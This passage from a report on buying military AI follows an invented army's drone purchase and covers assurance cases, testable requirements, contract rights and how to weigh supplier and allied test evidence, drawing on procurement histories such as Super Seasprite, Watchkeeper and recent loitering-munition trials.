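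In that month Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported on an answer to a freedom of information request. The ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. The answer concerns office work and is not evidence that the ministry has lost track of AI in its drones or aircraft. The directive exempts low-risk office tools, but it requires documents made with the help of AI to be labelled, as its own foreword is. Without a central record, the ministry will find it hard to check whether other authors follow the rule. The invented army's list of every purchase containing learned software would avoid the same problem for equipment, if someone keeps it up to date.

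### A method for the invented army

The army could take its division of duties from Britain and its method from the United States. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a process built around written claims. Kapusta, Jin and their colleagues work for the Pentagon's AI office, the non-profit MITRE Corporation and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory.

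The process has three phases. During preparation, the team describes the need and the system and writes down its claims. It also agrees what evidence would support those claims and how reviewers will decide whether to accept the case. The team then tests the system, fixes what it can and tests again until the reviewers accept the main claim. After the system enters service, the team monitors it and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears.

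A single assurance case is attractive mainly because it brings together work that specialists usually do separately. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot whose security testers look for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Neither group asks whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. The US Army's separate test groups left much the same gap with the Sergeant York. Using one word for both safety and security, as Chinese, German and Swedish do, can make this worse. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) warns that because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both, reviewers may check the analysis of accidental hazards without asking for an analysis of threats.

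The framework does not specify a required level of performance, test methods or roles. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes will need more detail before they can apply it. They also expect the system's developers to set the acceptance criteria. The invented army should set them itself, because the developer here is the company selling the drone.

### The claims

Kapusta and colleagues begin every case with the same top claim, that a system used within its scope will produce the intended outcomes throughout its life "without introducing unacceptable risks". The army has to replace each of these general phrases with something a trial could disprove.

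For the drone, the scope is daylight flight over forest, below a stated height, with no more than light snowfall. The intended outcome is that reconnaissance teams find more armoured vehicles. The most obvious risk is that false reports send artillery or patrols to the wrong place. The top claim might then read:

*In the stated conditions, a trained team using the software reports more of the armoured vehicles present than the same team watching raw video, and sends no more false reports than headquarters can check, for as long as this version of the software is in service.*

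The army can set the exact figures when it writes its requirements. The company's claim of 95 per cent is left out because it concerns only the software, not the team using it.

Nobody can test the top claim in one go, so the army divides it into four smaller ones.

| Claim | Main evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The software marks enough of the vehicles, and few enough other things, in the stated conditions | Winter flights over vehicles whose positions only the testers know | The software responds to tracks in the snow |
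| The army knows how much nets, decoys and worse weather reduce performance, and operators can tell when it has dropped | Trials with a red team, and flights outside the envelope | The opponent's nets differ from those in the trial |
| Teams report more accurately with the software than without it | The same teams search comparable areas with the software on and off | Teams tried harder because testers were watching |
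| Every drone runs the version that the unit tested, and the army will notice if performance declines | Version records, and regular flights over known vehicles | The company changes the software during a repair |

The army should then look for ways the top claim could be false even if all four claims were true. For example, the drone's battery might fail in the cold, or jamming might cut off the video before anyone sees a box. The case has to cover such failures, or it will show only that the software works, not that the whole drone does. It can do this by citing results from the existing test engineers, who know how to check batteries and radios.

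### The argument

The evidence for the first claim might be that the software marked the required share of vehicles during the winter flights. To use that result to support a claim about war, the army has to write down the reasoning that connects the two.

The testers chose the vehicles' positions at random, in the types of forest where the army expects to fight. They flew on days spread across the winter. The company did not know the positions and had never seen footage of the sites. The opponent's vehicles look enough like the ones in the trial for the results to apply to them.

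Most of these steps describe how the unit ran the trial, so it can check them from its records. The last step is an assumption about the opponent, which test engineers can't confirm from the flights. An intelligence officer, however, might know that the opponent has started welding cages onto its turrets. People who read only the detection rate probably wouldn't think to ask that officer.

The army can also use the argument to find where a little more evidence would help most. For example, borrowing one captured vehicle for two days may help more than flying another fifty flights over its own tanks.

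### The doubts

Specialists call a doubt of this kind a defeater. One defeater is that the evidence is wrong, for example because a tester recorded a vehicle's position incorrectly. Another is that the evidence is accurate but does not support the claim. A third is that the claim itself is false, as when the software repeatedly fails to mark a vehicle painted white.

Tracks in the snow can keep accurate evidence from supporting the claim. Testers have to drive a tank into a clearing before they can fly over it, and the tank leaves two dark lines leading to its position. If the software has learned to respond to those lines, the detection rate will be high and correctly recorded, but it will be weak evidence that the software can detect a tank that has stood still through a night of snowfall. The unit can check this by flying again after fresh snow has covered the tracks. It can also drive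 a tank in and out and fly over the empty clearing. If the software marks a tank there, the doubt is justified and the army must narrow the claim or ask the company to retrain the model. The extra flights might take a day. If the army holds the weights, its engineers can also look at which pixels influence the result.

Some doubts will remain after any trial. *White paper* (2026), on the transfer of civilian research to defence, notes that adversaries and unexpected field conditions can undermine assurance arguments that rely on testing alone. For example, the opponent may build a new decoy the week after the trial. The army can limit its claim to the decoys it knows about, or require a second sensor to confirm a vehicle before artillery fires at it. In either case, it should record that the doubt remains.

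The drone programme should write the case, because it wants the purchase and should have to justify it. The independent unit should run the trials and keep the list of doubts. Anyone could add to the list, including drone operators and the company that lost the competition, which has good reason to look for real faults. Only the unit could close a doubt, and it would have to give a reason. The minister would receive the case with every open doubt attached, then accept or reject it. The unit would still have no veto, but it would be hard for a minister to deny later having been told about the tracks.

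### Whether the case becomes paperwork

The best argument against relying on assurance cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nrimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people aboard died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a forerunner of the assurance case, the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger and that a careful one would have caught it. People had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and they treated the safety case as a way to document this. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open when it handed over its part of the work.

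*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports discussions with people who might use assurance cases to certify machinery. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on a case, but objective criteria are hard to find and the guidelines for writing cases differ. Both writing and judging a case require expertise in safety and in data science. A supplier may also want to hide part of the case to protect its trade secrets, which would leave the army relying on a summary. And because a language model can produce a fluent, well-organised case in minutes, a tidy document is now weaker evidence that anyone has thought about the problem.

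These are good reasons to distrust a finished case, but they don't show that an army would decide better without one. Officials would still judge the drone, but their reasons would be harder to find. The Sergeant York's data sheet left out how far one test had fallen short of its plan. If the US Army had had to state beforehand which claim that test would support, leaving the number out would have been more awkward. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who would use them, but he did not recommend abolishing them. Still, there seems to be little direct evidence that such cases prevent failures, and the argument for them rests mostly on experience and common sense.

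The invented army could limit its case to twenty pages and put the test data in annexes. It should fix the claims before the first flight and record any later change, so that nobody can quietly lower the standard to match the result. The unit's head could also compare the first draft with the final version. If nobody has narrowed a claim or added a flight after a whole winter, in a case for new software over unfamiliar terrain, probably nobody has been using the case.

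## Writing requirements that can be tested and contracts that allow testing

The invented army's assurance case still depends on words such as "more" and "enough". Before signing a contract, the army has to replace them with numbers, state the conditions in which the numbers apply, and get the company to agree to a trial that the drone could fail. The company has much less reason to agree to such a trial once it has the order.

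The reconnaissance regiment's first draft reads: *The drone should use AI to help operators find enemy armour quickly and accurately.* No trial could show that a drone had failed to meet this requirement.

### Why "90 per cent accurate" is not a requirement

A requirement that software be "90 per cent accurate" is inadequate, because software that meets it can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose that software searches images of 1,000 vehicles, 10 of which are missile launchers. It detects 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles. That gives 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of the alerts are right.

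The cause is the base rate, the share of vehicles that are actually launchers. When launchers are rare, even a small error rate on the other vehicles produces more false alerts than correct ones. The same software looks far better on a test set with a higher share of launchers.

| Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
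| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

A supplier could honestly report the bottom row to an army that will fight in the top one.

"Accurate" could also mean the share of all vehicles that the software classifies correctly. The software in the example scores 95 per cent by that measure, but software that never flags anything would score 99 per cent, because 990 of the 1,000 vehicles are not launchers. Finding all ten launchers would raise the share of alerts that are correct to only 17 per cent, whereas cutting the false-alert rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to nearly half.

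Whether 15 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. An analyst who checks 59 vehicles instead of 1,000 saves a lot of work and still finds nine of the ten launchers. If the alerts go straight to an artillery battery, it will fire at about 50 vehicles that are not launchers. A requirement therefore needs a separate limit for each type of error, and the army must base those limits on how it will use the system.

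### A requirement for the drone

The army's second draft has five parts. The figures are invented.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Mark armoured vehicles on live video so that an operator can decide whether to report them |
| Operating envelope | Daylight; 100 to 300 metres above forest; bare or snow-covered ground; no more than light snowfall; listed vehicle types, at least half visible from the air |
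| Error types | A miss is a vehicle that stays in the picture for five seconds without getting a box. A false alert is a box that stays on anything else for more than one second |
| Acceptance threshold | Boxes on at least 80 per cent of vehicles and no more than two false alerts per flying hour, over bare ground and over snow separately |
| Outside the envelope | Warn the operator within ten seconds, and show any further boxes as unreliable until conditions improve |

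How errors are defined matters as much as the threshold. A tank may appear in hundreds of video frames, so a company that counts frames could report a high score while its software missed whole vehicles. False alerts have to be counted per hour because nobody can count all the bushes, boulders and shadows that the software correctly ignored. The army applies the threshold separately to snow because software that found 95 per cent of vehicles over bare ground and 65 per cent over snow would still average 80 per cent.

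The regiment expects to fly six hours a day and pass over about three visible armoured vehicles. At the threshold, operators would see two or three correct boxes a day and twelve false ones. That is probably tolerable if they can zoom in and dismiss a tractor in a few seconds. Eighty per cent is well below the 95 per cent in the company's brochure, but it applies to the forest and snow where the army expects to fight. If the company won't accept the lower figure in those conditions, the army will have reason to doubt the system before spending any money.

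The requirement in the last row is the hardest to meet. A drone can measure its height and the light, so the company can reasonably promise a warning when either leaves the envelope, but the company can't promise that the software will recognise when a kind of camouflage is unfamiliar. The contract should require warnings only for conditions that the drone can measure, and the army will have to explore the others in trials.

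### How states are changing the way they buy

Goussac and Boulanin want ministries to write requirements that are "explicit, testable and contractable" before they invite bids, because requirements are difficult to add later. They also want officials to ask whether the army needs AI for the task. The second draft does not settle that question, since a company could meet most of its requirements with a better camera.

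A SIPRI study from February 2026 uses public documents, interviews and a closed workshop to examine how Ukraine, the United States and Britain are trying to buy military AI faster. All three states are working more closely with suppliers, buying in smaller steps and trying different ways of getting assurance. Ukrainian units can buy directly from a state-run online marketplace with more than 1,000 products. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details are public. The American Replicator programme set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using a contracting route that avoids the usual federal purchasing rules. Britain now aims to deliver equipment within five years and digital projects within three, and prefers to field a basic version early and improve it later.

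Small steps suit machine-learning software, because an army can find out within months what it should have asked for. But each step needs its own threshold, or the basic version may become permanent. Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that close contact with suppliers also risks letting companies shape the requirements. They found it hard to establish how states apply their commitments on responsible AI under the faster procedures.

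A mid-sized army at peace should be careful about copying these examples, since one of the three states is fighting for survival and the other two are very large customers. It could more easily adopt the study's recommendation that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, required documents and test methods. Companies that can't meet those expectations could then drop out before anyone pays for a trial.

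### The Super Seasprite

Australia's contract for Super Seasprite helicopters used a different standard from the one applied by the officials who had to approve the aircraft. According to *The Super Seasprite*, the Australian National Audit Office's account of the project, Australia spent more than A$1.4 billion on the helicopters and related items such as missiles, spares and support, but never accepted a helicopter in the full version it had ordered.

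The 1997 contract with the American company Kaman did not require DO-178B, an aviation standard for developing software, although the standard already existed. Australian airworthiness officials used it to judge the flight control software, so Kaman could deliver a helicopter that met the contract but not the rules for flying it. In 2001 officials estimated that a change to fix the problem would cost A$1 million to A$2 million, but nobody made the change.

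The fault could make the automatic flight control system push the controls to one extreme without a command from the pilot. This happened four times in about 1,600 flying hours, not counting flight tests, whereas the design standard for potentially catastrophic failures was one in a million hours.

Kaman told the auditors that it could not complete the programme because the standard was missing, and maintained that its helicopters met the contract. Kaman had an obvious interest in that explanation. ANAO also blamed an unrealistic budget, too much new equipment in a small helicopter, and a shortage of qualified staff in the project office. But the missing requirement was probably the cheapest of these problems to fix.

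Australia also failed to use its right to withhold all payments when Kaman missed a critical milestone. Officials paid for missed milestones in full or in part, or amended the contract to weaken the milestones. By mid-2003 they had spent a large share of the budget without accepting any helicopters. They had little contractual power over the subcontractors developing the software. Provisional acceptance made their position worse, and the warranty on all nine provisionally accepted helicopters ran out before the government cancelled the project.

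The results of testing and review did not always reach the people who needed them. In July 2005 an internal review recommended that the navy stop pursuing this helicopter for its ships. The recommendation appeared only in a confidential version, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone outside the group overseeing the review had received it. A briefing for the minister ten days later didn't mention the review.

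### Watchkeeper

Britain's Watchkeeper surveillance drone had much clearer requirements. One required at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting all five stationary tank targets in four square kilometres of open ground within eight minutes. This example comes from *Written evidence submitted by Mr David C*, a submission to Parliament by a former official who managed the drone in service from 2020 to 2022.

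The requirement is stricter than it looks. If the system detects each tank independently, it needs a 99 per cent chance of finding each one to have a 95 per cent chance of finding all five. A system that finds each tank 95 per cent of the time, as the invented company claims, will find all five only 77 per cent of the time. As David C quotes it, the requirement also covers only open ground and sets no limit on false alarms, so a crew could pass even if it often mistook bushes for tanks.

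The bigger problem was that the Ministry of Defence could declare success without meeting its requirements. It declared full operating capability on 30 November 2018, when, by David C's account, it had fully accepted only one of the 11 key requirements, and not the one for tank detection. The formal definition of full capability required only that one battery, at 90 days' notice, be able to support a stabilisation operation in a limited range of conditions. By September 2021 the ministry had fully accepted 48 per cent of the 1,910 more detailed requirements and had deleted or traded away another 17 per cent.

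Payment didn't depend on performance either. David C put the contracted cost at about £86,700 a day, however little the drone flew. In 2021–22 it flew at a rate of fewer than 450 hours a year, against a planned 6,000. The supplier, Thales, also sold the spares, the maintenance and a £225 million upgrade, so he argued that it had no incentive to make the drone reliable.

He was giving his own opinion and had not worked on the original purchase, and Thales might well dispute his account of its motives. Other evidence supports the broad picture. The War Zone's *The UK Has Spent Nearly 15 Years Developing Watchkeeper Drones* (2018) reported that in January 2018 the drone still lacked the full safety clearance it needed for regular use. In *Military equipment (post-conflict)*, part of the Iraq Inquiry's report, a former head of defence procurement said that a minister had given a date for the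 drone's entry into service "under political pressure", before anyone properly understood the requirement. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the government decided in November 2024 to scrap 46 of the drones because technology had overtaken them. The defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in *Watchkeeper WK450* (2026) that the drones are due to leave service in March 2027.

### What carries over to learned software

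Neither aircraft depended on machine learning, but an army could repeat nearly all of these mistakes when buying a system that does. It could judge the software by a standard that isn't in the contract, pay before the trial, or declare a drone ready under a definition that leaves out the army's own requirements.

The remedy for the Seasprite's software works less well for a machine-learning model. Under DO-178B, developers trace code back to written requirements and test it against them. Nobody writes a requirement for each of the learned numbers in a model, so the army can't rely on naming an equivalent standard and must get more of the evidence from its own trial. The contract should therefore describe that trial, including who chooses the sites, who knows where the vehicles are, and how the testers count errors. It should also apply the requirement to every version the company delivers,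 since retraining can change how the software performs.

### Rights to put in the contract

| Right | Possible terms for the drone | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | Four drones for a winter trial, and permission to attack the software and examine its weights | A licence that bans reverse engineering could stop the red team |
| Logs | The drone records video, boxes and software version, and the army owns the recordings | Investigators need to see what the software saw when it missed a tank |
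| Notice of updates | Sixty days, with a written list of changes | Testers need time to decide what to retest |
| Refusing or reversing an update | No remote changes without consent, and the company supports the previous version for two years | An update may improve results in summer and worsen them in snow |
| Training-data provenance | Where, when and in what season the company obtained its footage, and who labelled it | Testers can look for gaps, unreliable sources and overlap with their own test data |
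| Publication of results | The army may send full results to parliament and allies, and publish a summary | Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results |
| Payment tied to trial results | Half the price is due only after the drone meets the threshold | The company has a reason to fix faults quickly |

Standard defence contracts may not cover some of these. CSIS notes that Britain's standard intellectual property conditions were written with patents, designs and technical documents in mind, not training data or model weights. It recommends escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the data, weights and settings, and the ministry can recover them if the supplier fails or refuses access. A small company may accept this more readily than handing over its main asset at the start. But testers can't use weights held in escrow during the trial, so as a compromise the company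 could let them examine the weights on its own premises.

The right to refuse updates could do harm if it also delayed urgent security fixes. The contract should separate changes to the model from repairs to the software around it, and the supplier should deliver them separately where it can. Refusing updates is harder with cloud services, because the supplier can change a model on its own computers without touching the customer's. Goussac and Boulanin describe "AI as a service", in which continuous updates are part of what the customer buys. The right to refuse is then of little use unless the supplier also agrees to keep the old version running.

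Buyers also need to think about logs. The Seasprite helicopter's navigation system sometimes drifted, and nobody fixed it, partly because they lacked data on the drift. The navy stopped flying the helicopter before officials had arranged to record that data.

The Seasprite also shows that a right to withhold money is not enough if the officials who can use it want the project to continue. In the invented army, the finance office would release the second half of the price only after the head of the test unit had certified the result. The minister could overrule this, but only in writing. A start-up might struggle to wait that long for the second payment, so the army could buy the trial drones outright. It should still expect a higher price, because the company takes on a risk that the army would otherwise carry.

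### When the supplier limits use

A system can meet every requirement and still be unavailable for a use the buyer wants. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or killing without human control. The dispute ended a $200 million contract, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

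The courts have disagreed about that label. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, a distinction that *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) considers the central point of the ruling. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label in a separate case, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

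A government answers for its lawful military operations in a way that a company does not, and a commander needs to know that a tool will be available during them. But a developer usually knows more than its customers about where a model is unreliable. A buyer that can't inspect the model should at least treat a refusal as possible evidence of the model's limits.

A smaller military should read the supplier's terms of use before writing the requirement, and fix those terms for the life of the contract. It could also lose access to a model because of a dispute between others. Before the California judge blocked its campaign, the Pentagon told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with Anthropic. If a foreign army had bought planning software from one of those contractors, the model inside it might have had to change. CSIS recommends that suppliers disclose the general-purpose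 models and other components in their products, and the countries where the computing takes place. It also wants contracts to include a minimum notice period before a supplier withdraws a service, and the tools and documents needed to move to another one.

Switzerland seems to have considered this kind of dependence before buying. The Swiss magazine Republik reported in December 2025 that army staff had assessed software from the American company Palantir and advised looking at alternatives. They were reportedly concerned that American authorities might gain access to sensitive data, and that the army would depend on Palantir's specialists to run the system. Palantir has disputed the magazine's reporting. Whether or not the report is accurate, a trial that measured detection rates could not have settled either concern. An army therefore has to decide how much dependence it will accept when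 it writes the requirement.

### What a small buyer can bargain with

An army that wants thirty drones can't pressure a supplier the way the Pentagon pressured Anthropic. A frontier laboratory will probably offer it standard terms, and may not mind losing the sale if the army declines them. The army has more leverage with a drone company, because an order the size of Romania's is a lot of money for many such firms, and a first customer in a new region can help them win others.

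The army has the most bargaining power while at least two companies are still competing. It should put the test rights in the invitation to bid, so that a company that refuses them risks losing to one that accepts. It can also offer things other than money, such as a winter test range, experienced operators and footage of snowy forest. It should withhold some of that footage for its own tests.

Buying jointly would help more. Five armies that together wanted 150 drones could insist on access that none of them would get alone, and share the cost of one winter trial. But each partner may add its own demands. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *It is broke — and it’s time to fix it* lists "requirements creep" among the wider problems of British procurement, and five armies buying together would probably be more prone to it than a single ministry. The partners could agree on the contract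 rights and the method of testing, then let each army set its own envelope and threshold. Even armies that buy separately could use the same clauses, which a supplier would then find harder to call unreasonable.

If a model's weights can be downloaded, the army doesn't have to bargain for access, and it can go on using the model if the developer closes or changes its mind. It still has to check the licence, which may restrict military use. There may also be no supplier to repair a fault, explain the training data or refund the price. The army needs its own engineers and computers to do the work a supplier would have done.

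For the drone, the army's engineers could take a published object-detection model and train it on their own winter footage. It might well find fewer vehicles than the company's software, but the army could fly it in the same trial as a comparison and fall back on it if the company refused to give the testers access.

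## Judging evidence from suppliers and allies

The winter trial will give the invented army two weeks of flying with four drones. The company has flown the same drone for years, and an ally may have tested it too, so most of the evidence about the software is already in other people's records. That evidence is worth using, but each test result comes from one version of the system, used in one place by particular people. The army has to work out how well it applies to a newer version flown over a snowy forest.

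### A procedure for borrowed evidence

The test unit can treat every outside report in the same way, whoever wrote it.

1. Ask for the full record, including the test plan, the raw counts, the recordings and any runs that the testers left out of the total. Find out who paid for the test and who chose the conditions.
2. Compare the test with the army's own use on five points: software version, configuration (camera, processor and settings), conditions, users and measures.
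3. Write down each mismatch as a gap, with a guess at how it might change the result.
4. Close the cheap gaps first, by asking for documents, scoring the old recordings again or running the new version on them.
5. Repeat a small part of the original test. If the unit can't reproduce the supplier's result in the supplier's own conditions, it shouldn't rely on the rest of the report.
6. Test the remaining gaps in the army's own trial, or narrow the claim in the assurance case so that it no longer depends on them.

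Officials would have no basis for choosing a number if they skipped most of this, as they will be tempted to, and took a few points off the supplier's figure. Snow might lower a particular model's score by three points or by sixty. A list of gaps is less satisfying than an adjusted percentage, but the unit can use it to decide where to fly.

Bad test results usually predict performance in new conditions better than good ones do. Software that misses tanks in open desert will probably miss them under trees as well, but finding every tank in the desert doesn't show that it will find them in a forest.

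### The company's 96 per cent

The drone company sends the army a report of 96 per cent recognition, based on 480 correct answers in 500 video clips. It filmed the clips in a desert in summer, and they show three types of vehicle that the army's opponent does not own. These details and those below are invented, but a real report could easily contain them.

| Point | Company's test | Army's use | Gap to test |
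|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.1 | 3.4 | Did retraining make anything worse? |
| Configuration | Full-quality video on an office computer | Compressed video on the drone's own processor | Does the smaller processor miss or delay boxes? |
| Conditions | Desert, summer, clear view | Forest, bare or snow-covered ground, vehicles half hidden | How many vehicles does the software find in woodland and snow? |
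| Vehicles | Three types | The opponent's types | Does it find vehicles with a different shape? |
| Users | Company engineers | Soldiers on a long shift | Do operators notice the boxes and judge them correctly? |
| Measures | Correct labels on vehicles already found | Missed vehicles, and false alerts per flying hour | What are the two error rates? |

The last row could matter more than the desert. In this report, "recognition" means that the software correctly labelled a vehicle after drawing a box around it. The company discarded the clips where the software drew no box. If it had filmed 700 vehicles and the software boxed 500 of them, the software found and correctly labelled 480 out of 700, or 69 per cent. The report also doesn't measure false alerts, because it has no footage without vehicles. With the original recordings, the unit could check for missed vehicles and false alerts in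 a few days without flying.

Running version 3.4 on the old clips would take even less time. A lower score would be a clear warning, but a higher one would be weaker evidence because the company may have used those clips to train the new version.

Some gaps may help the drone. If it carries an infrared camera, a warm engine should stand out better against snow than against hot sand. The unit should therefore test its guesses about whether each gap helps or hurts the drone's performance.

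The report is still reasonable evidence that an older version could tell three vehicle types apart in clear view, so the army can spend only a flight or two on vehicles in the open and the rest of its time on woodland and snow.

### Four misses and a contract

Stark, a Berlin start-up, makes a loitering munition called Virtus, a drone that circles over an area until an operator approves a target and then dives into it with a warhead. In October 2025 the company took four of the drones to Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya. It launched two and both missed, according to Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen people involved. Two more failed later that month at Munster in northern Germany. One missed by over 150 metres and the other crashed in woodland, according to torre.news' *One firm’s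 aircraft reportedly missed targets during military trials*, which cites the newspaper Bild. DroneXL (2025), citing the Financial Times, also reports four attempts without a hit.

The record should also include the two drones that Stark did not launch in Kenya. The Jerusalem Post reports that insiders claim the company left early because the tests were going badly. Kenya, with temperatures of 35 degrees and torrential rain, was also an odd place to judge a weapon meant for Lithuania. But the drone did no better in Germany in autumn, so the climate probably doesn't fully explain the poor results.

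Stark replied that the exercises were experimental and that it had successfully flown more than a dozen missions in Kenya, according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. This may be true without contradicting the reports, because a drone can fly a mission without hitting a target. The Spectator Australia quotes a blunter response, that the company had crashed "a hundred times" and that this was how it tested. That is a respectable way to develop a drone, and a buyer should ask for the crash records, which would be much more informative than four misses.

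In December, General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior soldier, said that Virtus and its rival, Helsing's HX-2, had each achieved a hit probability above 90 per cent in recent tests. He considered this enough to start buying, according to Kohanets and Frolova in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. If a drone hits nine times in ten and each shot is independent, it will miss all four shots in a set of four about once in 10,000 sets. So something important probably changed between the trials, perhaps the drone, the target or the way of counting. Outsiders can't tell which, because the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, had declined on security grounds to discuss the leaked October results.

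The German parliament's budget committee approved the first orders on 25 February 2026. They were worth about €536 million, according to Connor and Shelton (2026), in *Germany news*, and the two companies received roughly equal shares despite their very different reported results in October. The terms were more cautious than the sum suggests:

- The committee capped each framework contract at €1 billion. Stark's could originally have reached €2.86 billion, according to DroneXL (2026).
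- Orders above the cap need fresh approval from parliament, as Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports.
- Stark (2026) says that it will deliver several thousand systems within two years of passing qualification, the formal process of proving that a weapon is safe and works.
- The contracts contain criteria for ending them early, and an "innovation clause" that requires current technology.

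Germany had also ordered a large number of both drones by April 2025 for long trials with its troops, according to Calibre Defence's *Germany orders loitering munitions from Stark and Helsing*. A smaller army could copy this arrangement by buying a trial batch first and then placing a limited order that depends on further tests.

Both drones have since passed live-fire tests, Virtus in August 2026 and HX-2 in November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). Overall qualification is still under way, according to the official announcement in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), which does not give the number of shots or hits. Much of the testing took place at the Bundeswehr's weapons centre in Meppen, which belongs to the procurement agency.

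Denmark now has a practical interest in these results. Soldiers from its reconnaissance regiment in Varde recently became the first Danish unit to complete operator training on Virtus, according to hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026). A Danish tester who wanted to rely on the German tests would need to know at least whether Denmark has the version that passed at Meppen and how many times it fired there.

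### Several hit rates for one drone

Helsing's HX-2 reportedly hit with all 17 drones launched at Munster. During a US Army exercise in Lithuania in 2026, it hit its target on 15 of 17 flights and narrowly missed on the other two, with some flights under jamming, according to Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*. In Ukraine it hit 5 targets out of 14, according to a Ukrainian document described in Militarnyi's *WELT*. Helsing (2026) rejects the idea that Ukraine was losing interest in the drone. It says the HX-2 achieved hit rates at or near 100 per cent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, and that the Ukrainian unit that tested it asked for over 1,000 more.

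All of these figures could be accurate. According to Militarnyi, the Ukrainian document mentions unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls. DroneXL instead attributes a hit rate of 36 per cent, probably the same figure rounded, to Russian electronic warfare. A buyer needs to know which explanation is right, because a software update may fix the touch controls, but any war with Russia will involve jamming.

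Militarnyi also relays a Bloomberg report that only a quarter of the HX-2 drones in one front-line test launched, which sources blamed on the catapult. A hit rate calculated only from launched drones would leave out such failures, so a military reviewing the results can ask what happened to every drone the testers unpacked.

If a picture caption in hartpunkt's *Näher an die Truppe* (2026) is right, the Bundeswehr, the buyer that knows these weapons best, seems to expect a much lower hit rate in combat than the 90 per cent on a range. The caption says that it apparently expects an effective hit rate of at least 25 per cent in combat, which presumably allows for drones that the enemy jams or shoots down.

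### Sharing ranges and testers

Armies that can't afford their own ranges can sometimes borrow one. The European Defence Agency, which helps EU states cooperate on equipment, has a test and evaluation strategy for 2025 to 2035 that builds on a network of national defence test centres and encourages standard procedures. An online platform is meant to show the available centres and what they can do, according to the agency's *EDA Coordinates Efforts to Develop Military Testing* (2024). The invented army could use the platform to look for a northern range with snow and armoured vehicles. In June 2026 the agency also signed an agreement with the European Commission's research service, whose test facilities had until recently been closed to defence work, according to *EDA signs partnership with EU Commission's Joint Research Centre* (2026).

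The European Defence Agency also runs field trials. Before a 2025 campaign near Rome, its experts visited six companies from six countries to check their uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles against technical, reliability and safety standards, according to Defence Industry Europe's *EDA tests autonomous systems in preparation for 2025 Operational Experimentation (OPEX) campaign*. The Italian Army then hosted the trials in June and July. Because they concerned military logistics, their results would be of little use in judging how well a system finds tanks in snow. Still, one visiting team did work that several ministries might otherwise have repeated. In a newer €35 million programme, the agency is to test products in conditions drawn from the war in Ukraine, which should be closer to combat, according to Defence Industry Europe's *European Commission and European Defence Agency launch €35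 million BraveTech EU phase*.

NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, had a network of 182 test centres in 28 countries by 2024. It exists mainly to help start-ups develop products, and a centre that works for a start-up may not be free to show the results to a buyer. An army that wants to use a centre should hire it directly or get the start-up's written consent to see all the results.

### Ammunition as a model

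A shared range saves less money if every country insists on repeating the test. This still happens with artillery shells, because each EU state has its own procedures for checking that ammunition is safe and works. A manufacturer may have to repeat much the same tests for several customers. The European Defence Agency's *EDA to coordinate ammunition qualification tests* (2026) announced a €50 million programme to change this, beginning with 155-millimetre shells. Under common procedures, ammunition tested in one state would not need retesting in the others, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations align ammo safety tests in €50m defence programme overhaul* (2026).

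This arrangement would be attractive for AI, but shells are a much easier case. The manufacturer makes millions to the same design, and a shell that is safe to store in Portugal is very probably safe to store in Poland. A vision model may change every few weeks, and its error rate depends on what is in front of the camera. Armies could sensibly recognise each other's methods and counts, but each would still have to decide whether the test conditions matched its own. The ammunition programme also follows two decades of European cooperation on testing, so an AI version is unlikely soon.

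One part of the ammunition work, the "round robin" test, would transfer more quickly. National laboratories take part in these tests, which the European Defence Agency (2023) describes as a way to compare and validate results from different laboratories. Five armies could do the same with the drone. Each would run the same version of the software on the same ten hours of secret footage and count the misses and false alerts. If one army reported 40 misses and another 70, they would know that they were counting differently before any army relied on another's trial. The test would take little more than staff time and would give a small test unit some evidence of its own competence.

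### Why results stay private

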